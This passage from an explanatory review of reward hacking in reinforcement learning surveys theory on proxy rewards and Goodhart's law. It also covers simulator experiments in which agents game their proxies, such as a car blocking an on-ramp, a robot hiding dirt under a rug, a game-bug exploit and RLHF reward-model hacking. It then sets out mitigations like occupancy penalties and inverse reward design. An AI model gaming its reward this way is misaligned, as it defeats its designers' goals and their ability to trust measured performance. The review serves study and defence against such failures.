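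Some penalties compare the agent's actions with the base policy's in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty from a very broad class of this kind can guarantee an improvement. In their counterexample, one state is truly good but has a low proxy reward, and leaving it leads permanently to a state that is truly bad but has a high proxy reward. The base policy leaves the good state with a probability of 1 percent per step, and the new policy with a probability of 2 percent. The two policies are almost identical in each state, but the difference adds up over time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the new policy's share of time in the good state is a third lower. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences in occupancy when they train agents, although occupancy measures are awkward to estimate.

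### Small test error and large regret

Engineers often check a learned reward by its average error on test data instead of by correlation, but the same problem arises. In the boat example, the proxy equals the true reward on 99 percent of the base policy's steps and is off by 2.5 on the other 1 percent, so its average error is 0.025.

The best policy races all the time and averages 1, while the looping agent averages −1, so its regret is 2, the highest possible in this game. If the base policy loops on only 0.1 percent of steps, the average error falls to 0.0025, but the regret is still 2. For any positive error a team will accept, there is a test distribution on which this proxy passes and the agent then does as badly as possible.

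A low average test error does guarantee low regret if the test data covers every pair, but the error must be very small. Suppose every pair makes up at least a share m of the test data, and the average error is ε. The error on any single pair is then at most ε/m. In the worst case, the proxy undervalues the best policy and overvalues the agent's policy by this amount each, so the regret is at most 2ε/m. With m at 1 percent, guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.0005, fifty times smaller than the error in the example. Realistic environments have so many states that m is tiny or zero, so the required accuracy is unattainable.

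*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes optimising a policy against a learned reward as a distributional shift in itself. This is another case of behaviour shift, because training moves the agent away from the data on which the engineers measured the reward's error.

### Rewards that no policy can hack

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) examine whether a proxy could be safe under any amount of optimisation. They call two reward functions *hackable* if one policy has a higher return than another under the first function but a lower return under the second. If no such policies exist, the pair of functions is *unhackable*, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

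Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the proxy includes only the attic, the pair is hackable, because a clean attic scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen under the proxy but lower under the true reward. If the proxy includes the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because the kitchen adds no more to the true reward than either of those rooms.

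Whether a proxy can safely leave out fine detail also depends on the exact values. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives each a value of 1. This proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen's true value is 3 instead, the proxy becomes hackable, because it still ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, even though together they are truly worth only 2.5.

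So far the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can choose at random, the proxy for the attic and bedroom is no longer safe. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that in every environment with finitely many states and actions, two rewards are unhackable over the set of all policies, including random ones, only if they rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return.

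The argument is simplest when the agent can choose randomly between policies at the start and then stick with its choice. Suppose the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair and neither is constant. Then one policy is best on both rewards and another is worst on both. Mixing these two with different odds produces every level of return in between. Any other policy therefore matches one mixture on the proxy and one on the true reward. If these mixtures differ, a third mixture halfway between them beats the policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, which would make the pair hackable. The two mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, so the rewards rank all policies identically.

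The theorem holds for any set of policies that contains a policy along with all its slight variations. It therefore still applies when we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic. For a finite set of policies, however, a nontrivial unhackable proxy always exists.

Laidlaw and colleagues consider this standard clearly too restrictive, and say only rescaled versions of the true reward meet it. That claim is slightly too strong, since adding potential-based bonuses also keeps the ranking of policies the same. But they are right that the standard is too restrictive, because hardly any reward a person could write would meet it.

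The two approaches nearly coincide when the list contains just two policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition of hackability to a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the proxy. If the optimised policy does better on the proxy, as it normally will, the rewards are hackable relative to this pair exactly when it does worse than the reference on the true reward. That is Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of hacking, without the correlation requirement. A designer who needs only this one comparison to come out well needs far less than unhackability.

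### When the dynamics change

The results so far concern one environment, or at least rewards that give each state and action the same value in every environment. Learned rewards can also fail when the *dynamics* change, meaning the probabilities with which actions lead to new states. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) studies what can be inferred about a reward from data. Often several rewards fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data, so the reward is only *partially identifiable*.

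For a small example, suppose a system learns a reward by watching an expert operate a robot vacuum cleaner. In the training flat there is a door sill, and when the robot drives at it, it gets across half the time and gets stuck half the time. The true reward is 1 for crossing and −1 for getting stuck, so an attempt is worth 0 on average. The expert's decision whether to try depends only on this average. If the learned reward is x for crossing and y for getting stuck, the data therefore establish only that

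0.5x + 0.5y = 0

The customer's flat has a lower sill, so the robot gets across 90 percent of the time. The true value of an attempt there is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Under the learned reward, its value is 0.9x + 0.1y, which can be any number. For example, it is −100 if x is −125 and y is 125. Those values fit the training data perfectly because they average to 0 in the training flat. In the customer's flat, however, they would make the robot do almost anything to avoid the door.

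Skalse and colleagues prove the general version. For any true reward, any two sets of dynamics and any target value for each state and action, there is a reward that matches the true one on average under the first dynamics and takes exactly the target values under the second wherever the two dynamics differ. The proof solves two equations like those for the door sill, which always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

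In a fixed environment, most of the data sources examined leave ambiguity about the reward that is harmless for finding the best policy. The same ambiguity becomes harmful when the reward moves to an environment with different dynamics, for example from a simulator to a real robot, so testing in the training environment wouldn't expose the problem.

The theorem assumes that the reward depends on where an action leads. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, this kind of ambiguity disappears, but it is a substantive assumption that outcomes don't matter separately. The theorem also assumes that the data depend on the reward only through expected values, as expert demonstrations do. If people instead compare short stretches of behaviour, and make mistakes in a known statistical pattern, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every transition that is possible in training,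 and leave undetermined only the rewards of transitions that were impossible there.

The theorem also shows only that a terrible reward fits the data, not that a learning algorithm would choose it. An algorithm that prefers small, simple rewards would be unlikely to produce −125 and 125. But that would be due to its preference for simplicity, and the data provide no evidence that this preference is right for the new flat.

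### Four ways a correlation breaks

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional kind arises from noise alone. If a measure equals the goal plus a random error, choosing the highest scores also favors large positive errors. Suppose the goal and the error are independent and have the same bell-shaped distribution around 0. A candidate that scores 4 then has an expected goal value of 2. This is lower than its score but still well above average, so picking high scorers is worthwhile. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and describes the regressional kind as the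 easiest to beat because one can estimate the error and discount the score.

Whether a high score on a measure still indicates progress toward the goal depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak Goodhart effect when the errors follow a normal distribution. But if extreme errors are more common because the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. Ordinary data contain few extreme cases, so a designer may find it hard to tell which distribution the errors follow.

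In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions. In the first, a simplified model was good enough only in the observed range, as when a straight line fits a short piece of a curve. In the second, the relationship itself changes at some point. For example, a wind gauge pushed past its design limits may start to read low, so its readings no longer correlate with wind damage as they did at lower speeds. The looping steps in the boat game and most environment shifts are changes of this second type.

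Causal Goodhart arises when acting on a measure breaks its connection with the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) offers a possible case for language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are both long and good. A reward model could then learn to reward length, and training against it would produce longer answers that are no more informative. Collecting more ratings of ordinary answers wouldn't necessarily correct this, since length does go with quality among those answers. Correcting it would require rating deliberately padded answers.

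In the adversarial kind, somebody with other goals responds to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people started breeding them. The vacuum cleaner that tips out its bin to collect the dust again does much the same thing, but unlike the breeders, who wanted money and didn't care about the authorities' aim, it has no goal apart from the reward its designers gave it. So a proxy can fail this way even when nobody is working against it.

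### Worst cases and typical cases

Most of these negative results show that a bad reward or a bad policy exists, but the rewards people use in practice may be nothing like the ones in the proofs.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of unhackability treats both directions of disagreement between the proxy and the true reward alike. A proxy therefore counts as hackable if some policy scores low on it but very well on the true reward. They point out that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest weighting each disagreement by how likely it is to arise in training, and accept that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

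Karwowski and colleagues tried to measure how often the problem occurs. They generated small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random transition tables, and drew random pairs of rewards. One reward in each pair served as the true reward, and they blended it with the other in varying proportions to create a series of proxies. They then optimised each proxy with increasing intensity. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, the fully optimised policy earned less true reward than a less optimised one.

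That figure isn't an estimate of how often real rewards fail. It depends on the mix of proxies in the experiment, and including more that resembled the true reward would have lowered it. It also includes drops of any size. Each drop is measured from the policy's own earlier peak, in training that starts from random behaviour, so a policy that dropped could still be far better than a sensible base policy.

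The geometric explanation is probably more useful than the percentage. The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction in that space. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is under 90 degrees, the true reward rises at first. Eventually the policy reaches a face and has to turn and move along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward. More optimisation means more turns, and each turn could make the true reward start falling. A smaller angle between the two rewards makes this less likely.

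The angle between two rewards depends on all possible behaviour, whereas the correlation r depends only on what the base policy does. In the boat game, r is 0.88 but the angle is about 109 degrees. A designer who knew the angle would not have used the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues use an upper limit on the angle to decide when to stop training. This prevented a drop in the true reward in every case they tried, but it also gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The boat game shows that a designer can't get that upper limit from a correlation on ordinary behaviour.

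The argument from typical rewards also has a weakness, because training doesn't sample behaviour at random. In the example, looping makes up 1 percent of the base policy's steps, so a typical step is unaffected, but an agent that maximises the proxy ends up doing nothing but looping. A rare flaw is harmless only if the learning algorithm can't find it, or if exploiting it yields less proxy reward than good behaviour.

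People also write rewards with the goal in mind, unlike the random rewards in Karwowski and colleagues' sample, so serious disagreement between reward and goal should be rarer. But people keep revising a reward until it looks right on the behaviour they have available, which removes the visible flaws and leaves the ones outside the development set.

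## Simulator experiments: the same environment under stronger optimisation

In a simulator, researchers can write down a true reward, hide it from the agent, and measure how it changes as the agent gets better at maximising a proxy. The environment stays the same throughout, so a fall in the true reward comes from behaviour shift or learner shift. These experiments therefore provide no evidence about environment shift.

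### Nine proxies in four simulators

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was an early systematic study of this kind. In its traffic simulator, a learning algorithm drives a few cars among simulated human drivers. In its COVID-19 simulator, the algorithm tightens or loosens social-distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. Other agents in the study give insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes or play Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane along a river.

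The nine proxies in the experiments fall into three types. A *misweighted* proxy contains the right quantities in the wrong proportions. A proxy with an *ontological* error uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed in place of commute time. A proxy with a *scope* error measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time.

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Type | Does a larger network lower the true reward? |
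|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Uses average speed for commute time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID-19 | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
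| Riverraid | Penalises jerky movement too little | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk for the patient's costs | Ontological | Yes, without a sudden drop |

Only one of the four misweighted proxies failed, compared with three of the four ontological ones. Nine proxies that researchers made up can't establish a general rule. But the pattern is plausible, because a misweighted proxy still penalises the bad outcome a little, unlike one that leaves it out.

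### What stronger agents did

In the main experiment, Pan and colleagues varied the size of the agent's neural network. The largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. They trained each agent on the proxy reward and then measured its true reward.

The clearest failure happened where an on-ramp joins a highway. The proxy was the average speed of all cars, and the true reward favoured short commutes. Agents with small networks merged onto the highway and slowed the other cars slightly, while agents with large networks stopped on the ramp and stayed there.

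Some invented numbers show why stopping can earn a higher reward. Suppose there are 18 cars on the highway and 2 on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge, everyone drives at 20 metres per second, so the average is 20. If the front car on the ramp stops, it blocks the one behind it, but the 18 highway cars speed up to 25. The average is then 18 × 25 / 20 = 22.5. Waiting longer doesn't lower the average any further, because a stopped car's speed is already zero, but it does lengthen that car's commute.

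This may also explain why the change was sudden. A car that hesitates and then merges anyway probably slows the highway without gaining anything, so a halfway point between merging and blocking would bring no benefit. Pan and colleagues call these jumps "phase transitions" and found them in four of the five cases where the true reward fell. A team that tuned its reward with small networks and then switched to a larger one would face learner shift with little warning.

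Not every failure in the table was clearly bad behaviour. In the COVID-19 simulator, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Many people would call that good policy. It counts as a failure because the true reward also accounts for how politically unpopular it is to restrict people before they see many others falling ill.

In the glucose simulator, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the expected cost to a patient short of money. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin, which raised the overall cost. In a later study with the same simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the roles, making health the true reward and giving the agent a proxy that prioritised the price of insulin. The researchers decide what counts as the "true reward" in these experiments, but the results can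 show how much optimising a proxy harms a goal that the proxy leaves out.

In Riverraid, the agents earned proxy reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Greater ability helped the score because larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, which earned points. However, some agents found a bug that kept the plane stationary at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

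### Other kinds of ability

A larger network doesn't always make a better agent, so Pan and colleagues also varied ability in other ways. When they trained one agent for longer on the Riverraid proxy that underpenalises jerky movement, the true reward rose and then fell, even though larger networks had caused no problem with that proxy. A "no" in the table therefore applies only to the kind of ability they varied.

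In the traffic simulator, the researchers rounded the agent's acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer control lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same. In the COVID-19 simulator, they gave the agent better information by testing more of the population, and the true reward fell slightly, again with no clear gain on the proxy. These two results are weaker evidence that optimisation caused the harm, because the better-equipped agents weren't scoring higher on the proxy.

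### Whether correlation gave a warning

To test whether these proxies were simply poor ones, Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each policy, once very early in training and once when the proxy reward peaked. In most cases the correlation was strongly positive both times, though somewhat lower for the trained agent. Only the average-speed proxy had a negative correlation.

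Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation for essentially the same proxy, but they measured it over the individual steps of a policy that imitates human drivers, not over whole runs of agents in training. The two results are compatible because the policies and the unit of measurement differ.

### An attempt to detect bad policies

Since the drops came suddenly, Pan and colleagues asked whether a detector could flag a bad policy without knowing the true reward. In their benchmark, Polynomaly, the detector is given a trusted policy that people have checked and must classify other policies as acceptable or problematic. One of the researchers labelled the policies according to their true rewards and removed the ambiguous ones, leaving 74 policies across five tasks, 38 of them problematic.

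Each detector tested runs the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compares its action probabilities with those the trusted policy would give in the same situation. It then summarises the differences over the run, for example by their average or range. A detector's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more unusual than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing scores 50 percent.

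A detector based on average differences reached 89 percent on one traffic task but only 53 percent on the average-speed proxy and 45 percent on COVID-19. A detector based on the range reached 88 percent on COVID-19 but only 57 percent on the traffic task with a scope error. Every detector with tabulated scores fell below 60 percent on at least one task, so an engineer would have to know in advance which one suits the problem. Dropping the ambiguous policies had also made detection easier.

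### Training with and without a penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to prevent the failure instead of detecting it. They reused the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators and added two tasks. In the first, a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler, where every tomato appears watered. The second was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model answers prompts and a reward model scores its answers. The proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward.

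The base policy for traffic imitated a standard model of human driving. The one for glucose imitated a conventional controller tuned by the simulator's designers, and the one for the pandemic imitated a mix of handwritten strategies and strategies that governments had used. The proxy was positively correlated with the true reward under every base policy.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs (higher is better). The fourth column gives the best result from any penalty tested.

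| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained with the best penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tried |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In all five tasks, agents trained on the proxy alone earned less true reward than the base policy, so each case meets the formal definition of reward hacking. In the traffic task, the agent again blocked the on-ramp, and its true reward was about 25 times worse than the base policy's. The traffic, pandemic and glucose agents had started as copies of the base policy, so starting from a sensible policy didn't prevent reward hacking.

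Laidlaw and colleagues took several of these tasks from earlier work on reward hacking and tuned the training so that hacking would occur when no penalty was applied. That is reasonable for testing a remedy, but the results can't be used to estimate how common reward hacking is.

The larger reward model in the RLHF experiment is itself a learned proxy, and Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on it directly because they found that it could also be hacked with enough optimisation. They separately had another language model compare the trained model's answers with the base policy's. With the best penalty, the trained model won a median of 52.8 percent of comparisons, a small improvement.

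### How occupancy regularisation works

The most successful penalties discouraged the agent from spending its time very differently from the base policy. The theorem about correlated proxies suggests subtracting λ√χ² from the proxy return, where χ² is the divergence between the two occupancy measures. It also suggests a strength for the penalty:

λ = (standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy) × √(1 − r²)

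A weaker correlation r therefore calls for a stronger penalty. Nobody can calculate χ² directly in a large environment, so the training algorithm estimates it. Each round has five steps:

1. Run the agent's current policy and the base policy in the simulator, and record the same number of runs from each.
2. Train a second neural network, the discriminator, to tell which of the two policies a pair of state and action came from. Its output gives an estimate of the ratio between the agent's share of time on that pair and the base policy's share.
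3. Average the ratios over the agent's steps and subtract 1, which gives an estimate of χ².
4. Subtract λ × (ratio − 1) / √χ² from the proxy reward for each of the agent's steps.
5. Update the agent's policy using these adjusted rewards, then start the next round.

In the invented boat game, the proxy gives a reward of 1 for racing, 0 for drifting and 1.5 for looping, but the true reward for looping is −1. The base policy loops 1 percent of the time and r is 0.88, so λ is about 0.24. For an agent that always loops, the ratio on looping steps is 100 and √χ² is 9.95. The penalty is about 2.37 per step, which reduces the reward for looping from 1.5 to −0.87. The reward for racing is still about 1, so the update pushes the agent back towards racing.

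The best policy under this penalty races about 96 percent of the time and loops about 4 percent. Its average true reward is 0.92, compared with 0.485 for the base policy and −1 for an agent that always loops. It still loops more than the base policy does, because the penalty for a small amount of extra looping is less than the reward gained from it.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared χ² with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual penalty in RLHF. KL grows with the logarithm of the ratio between how often the agent takes a step and how often the base policy does, so a step the agent takes 100 times as often counts as about 4.6 under KL but 99 under χ². In RLHF, models trained with χ² beat the base policy at five of the nine penalty strengths tested, while models trained with KL did so at two. KL was unreliable even at its best strength, where the model from one of the five runs won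 only 12 percent of comparisons with the base policy.

### Close in actions, far apart in outcomes

Most RLHF systems penalise differences in actions, which can miss small differences that add up over time. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with the glucose simulator, where the agent chooses a dose every five minutes, 288 times a day. A policy that is slightly more likely to give a bit less insulin looks almost identical to the base policy at each decision, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The action penalty stays small because it compares what the two policies would do at the same glucose level, even one that the base policy's patient would rarely reach. An occupancy penalty counts the unusual glucose levels themselves.

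The results partly support this. For glucose, the best action penalty gave a true reward of −73.4 thousand, no better than the base policy, whereas the best occupancy penalty gave −47.6 thousand. For the pandemic, the best action penalty again only matched the base policy. In traffic, however, action penalties reached −1.29 thousand, close to the best occupancy penalty's −1.15 thousand.

The distinction disappears for an ordinary chatbot that receives one prompt and gives one response, because its actions don't affect which prompts come next. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction to matter when language models hold long conversations or use tools, because their earlier actions then change the situations they encounter later.

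### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The best results in the table depend on choosing the right λ. In the traffic environment, a λ of 0.00004 produced the score of −1.15 thousand. With a penalty a quarter as strong, the agent scored −54.35 thousand, nearly as bad as with no penalty, so a designer who set λ too low could get a blocked ramp.

Setting λ too high also did harm in some cases. For glucose, a λ five times the best value gave −113.3 thousand, well below the base policy. In theory this shouldn't happen, since an agent can avoid the whole penalty by copying the base policy. The likely cause is the approximate training, perhaps errors in the discriminator.

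Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward. Liu and colleagues object that nobody could do this in practice, because the true reward is unknown during training. The objection is fair, since the results show that a good setting exists but not that a designer could find it without knowing the true reward.

### Training against the worst possible reward

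Liu and colleagues propose a different objective, called max-min training. The agent learns to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy. Training maximises their tighter bound on the true gain, so the algorithm doesn't have to search for the worst reward. The method closely resembles the occupancy penalty and also needs a discriminator. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier method trained its discriminator too little, so the agent still entered situations that the base policy never reached. They trained theirs for much longer. In the traffic simulator, the max-min agent spent no detectable time in such situations.

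They also chose r without looking at the true reward, mainly by comparing worst-case returns. In their results below, the worst-case columns leave out situations that the base policy never reached. These columns use a scale on which the base policy scores 0 and one unit is a standard deviation of the reward under that policy.

| Task | True reward, base policy | True reward, occupancy penalty | True reward, max-min | Worst case, occupancy penalty | Worst case, max-min |
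|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato watering | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| RLHF | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Max-min training beat the base policy on the true reward in all five tasks, which is good evidence that a designer can choose a usable setting without knowing the true reward. It also did much better in the worst case in most tasks. However, it achieved a lower true reward than the occupancy penalty in traffic, tomato watering and RLHF.

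A worst-case score of minus five million arises because the worst-case reward can put an enormous penalty on something the base policy almost never does, so the score is not a forecast. Every trained policy in the table has a worst-case score below 0, so the unmodified base policy would beat them all on this measure. The training fell well short of its objective, because an exact solution to the max-min problem could always copy the base policy and would therefore never score below 0.

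The choice of r also matters a great deal. Liu and colleagues tried nine values in each of four tasks, and only 13 of the 36 max-min policies beat the base policy on the true reward. In traffic, only r = 0.3 and r = 0.4 did. Based on the traffic and tomato results, Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value when r is unknown. That advice would have failed in the pandemic and glucose tasks, where values of 0.3 and 0.4 left the agents below the base policy and only values of 0.7 and above beat it.

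The two papers also report different results for the earlier method. In the tomato gridworld, Laidlaw and colleagues report true rewards of about 8.0 and 8.6 for occupancy penalties with a λ of 0.05 and 0.025. Liu and colleagues ran the same method with λ between 0.021 and 0.05 and never got a true reward above 0.84. Neither paper explains the gap, which may come from implementation details. Until someone explains it, the exact size of any improvement is doubtful.

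Liu and colleagues also developed a version for rewards that are weighted sums of known quantities, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. A designer can then read the worst reward as a short list of weights. In traffic, the distance between cars received the largest weight for every method, which suggests that designers should check it first. This version had the best true reward in the pandemic task, at −9.90, but it can't help if the designer doesn't know which quantities belong in the reward.

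### The need for a decent base policy

Both methods keep the agent near a base policy, so they depend on having a good one. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained agents on the true reward, which gives a rough idea of how much improvement was possible. The best penalty achieved 84 percent of that improvement in the traffic task and 86 percent in the glucose task, but only 21 percent in the pandemic task. The simulators differ in many ways, so the base policy may not be the whole explanation. Still, if the best pandemic strategy differs greatly from anything the base policy does, penalising that difference will keep the agent from finding it.

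For traffic and glucose, good base policies already existed, because people had spent years modelling drivers and designing insulin controllers. For the tomato robot, Laidlaw and colleagues made a base policy by training on the true reward and then adding a 10 percent chance of a random action. A designer with a new task and no reliable true reward couldn't make one this way.

In a new environment, the discriminator would also need runs of the base policy from that environment, and the assumed correlation would have to hold there too. Neither study moved a trained policy to a simulator with different roads, patients or infections. An agent that stays close to human driving on one highway could still meet a junction where human driving, or the proxy, works badly.

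### Penalties that don't use a base policy

A designer who already knows how an agent might cheat can instead penalise the cheating directly. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested this on a robot in a room with four patches of dirt. The robot can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. The proxy reward, from a cheap sensor, counts cells that don't look dirty, while the true reward counts only deliveries to the bin.

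The agent trained on the proxy hid dirt and delivered none. Osei then added penalties for each patch the agent covered and for any dirt it was still carrying at the end. The new agent hid no dirt and delivered two of the four patches. Both agents finished with a proxy reward of 23, so nobody could have distinguished them by that reward alone.

The penalty worked partly because it put the true reward back into training. Every patch that disappears from the sensor's view has either reached the bin or incurred the charge, so

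proxy gain = deliveries + charges

Osei gave the charges a weight of 2. Leaving aside discounting and the hints that speed up learning, the agent was therefore maximising deliveries + charges − 2 × charges, which equals deliveries − charges. Someone who knew both loopholes made this correction, and it doesn't help with a loophole the designer hasn't thought of.

Even with the corrected reward, the agent needed examples of honest cleaning, because hiding dirt takes one action while delivering it takes a sequence that random exploration seldom finds. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the stored examples, and performance fell back towards the cheating agent's. All the training used one room layout.

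Another approach is to discount rewards when the agent's own estimates or human raters disagree about them. Singha (2026) tested this with simulated raters in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, and cut visits to deceptive, high-reward cells in a gridworld by 93.6 percent. Average reward also fell from about 166 to 1.2. Most of that drop is intended, because the deceptive cells gave such large rewards, but reaching the proper goal gave a reward of 10, so the agent probably didn't get there often either.

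## Experiments that treat the written reward as evidence of the goal

In those simulators, the roads, patients and grids stayed the same between testing and use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues changed the map, so their experiments test environment shift. Their robot gets a reward meant for terrain without lava, then has to cross terrain that has some.

*Inverse Reward Design* proposes that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence of the goal rather than as its definition. If the designer was happy with the robot's behaviour on the training map, the reward is good evidence of what to do on that map, but hardly any evidence of what to do on terrain that wasn't there. The robot infers which true rewards could have led a competent designer to write the one it was given, and takes all of them into account when it plans. People interpret speech in a similar way. If somebody says that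 some of the apples are red, listeners usually conclude that others aren't, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

### From the proxy to the possible goals

The method starts with a model of the designer, who tends to choose proxies that produce good behaviour on the training map but makes mistakes:

P(proxy | true, training world) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average true return that a robot following the proxy would earn on the training map, and ∝ means "is proportional to". β measures how good the designer is at choosing a proxy. At β = 0 the designer picks one at random, and when β is large the designer almost always picks one of the best.

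The robot has the proxy and needs the true reward, so it reverses the formula with Bayes' rule:

P(true | proxy, training world) ∝ P(true) × exp(β × V) / Z(true)

P(true) is the *prior*, the probability of each candidate reward before the robot sees the proxy. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability afterwards. Z(true), the normaliser, is the sum of exp(β × V) over every proxy the designer could have written. It corrects for candidates that give high rewards to every path. If a candidate gives 100 points for any path, V is high whatever the designer wrote, so without Z that candidate would wrongly look very likely.

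Z is also the hardest part to compute. Four terrain types with ten possible weights each give 10,000 proxies, and finding V for each one requires working out how a robot would behave under it. If the weights can be any number, nobody can calculate the sum exactly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first uses a random sample of proxies. The second in effect assumes that the designer demonstrated the task β times on the training map, moving as a robot following the proxy would. This turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour.

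Finally, the robot draws a set of candidate rewards from the posterior and picks the path with the best worst-case score across the set.

### Crossing the lava or going round

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step. It can reach its target in 4 steps by crossing one lava cell, or in 8 steps by going around it. The lava weight is either 0, with a prior probability of 0.9, or −10, with a prior probability of 0.1.

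The training map had no lava, so the robot's path there never crossed any, whichever proxy the designer wrote. V is therefore the same for both candidates. The formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so they stay at 0.9 and 0.1.

| Path | Lava weight 0 | Lava weight −10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the lava | −4 | −14 | −5 | −14 |
| Go round | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

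Crossing scores −5 on average and −14 in the worst case, while going round scores −8. A robot that plans for the average therefore crosses, while one that plans for the worst case goes round.

If the prior is right, crossing is better on average, and the cautious robot gives up 3 points to avoid the risk. But −10 is a strangely small penalty for driving into lava. If the bad case were −1,000, crossing would average −104 and the averaging robot would go round too. So caution can come from a prior that gives disasters large penalties, or from the planner. Worst-case planning depends less on the disaster's exact probability, because the disaster only has to be among the sampled candidates. The samples can still miss it, though. A set of 10 contains no −10 candidate about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10), while a set of 50 misses it only 0.5 percent of the time.

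The result depends heavily on the training map. If the map had offered the same choice between crossing lava and going round it, and the designer had chosen a lava weight of 0 over the only alternative, −10, the robot would have crossed the lava in front of the designer, who would have let the reward stand. With β = 1, the probability that lava is bad would then fall from 10 percent to about 0.03 percent. With a much less reliable designer, at β = 0.1, it would fall only to about 6 percent.

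Worst-case planning also depends on where the zero is set. If every score in the table is measured relative to crossing, then crossing scores 0 for certain, while going round scores −4 if lava is harmless and +6 if it isn't. The worst case for going round is −4, so the cautious robot drives into the lava, even though only the zero point has changed.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and tried three reference points. The best was the average mix of terrain the robot encountered in training. In the example, this gives the sensible answer because the training paths contained no lava, so the lava term doesn't change. They expect the right reference point to vary from case to case, so the designer must also choose it correctly.

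### Lavaland

The experiments use Lavaland, a grid with a target to reach. The training maps are 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps are 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava.

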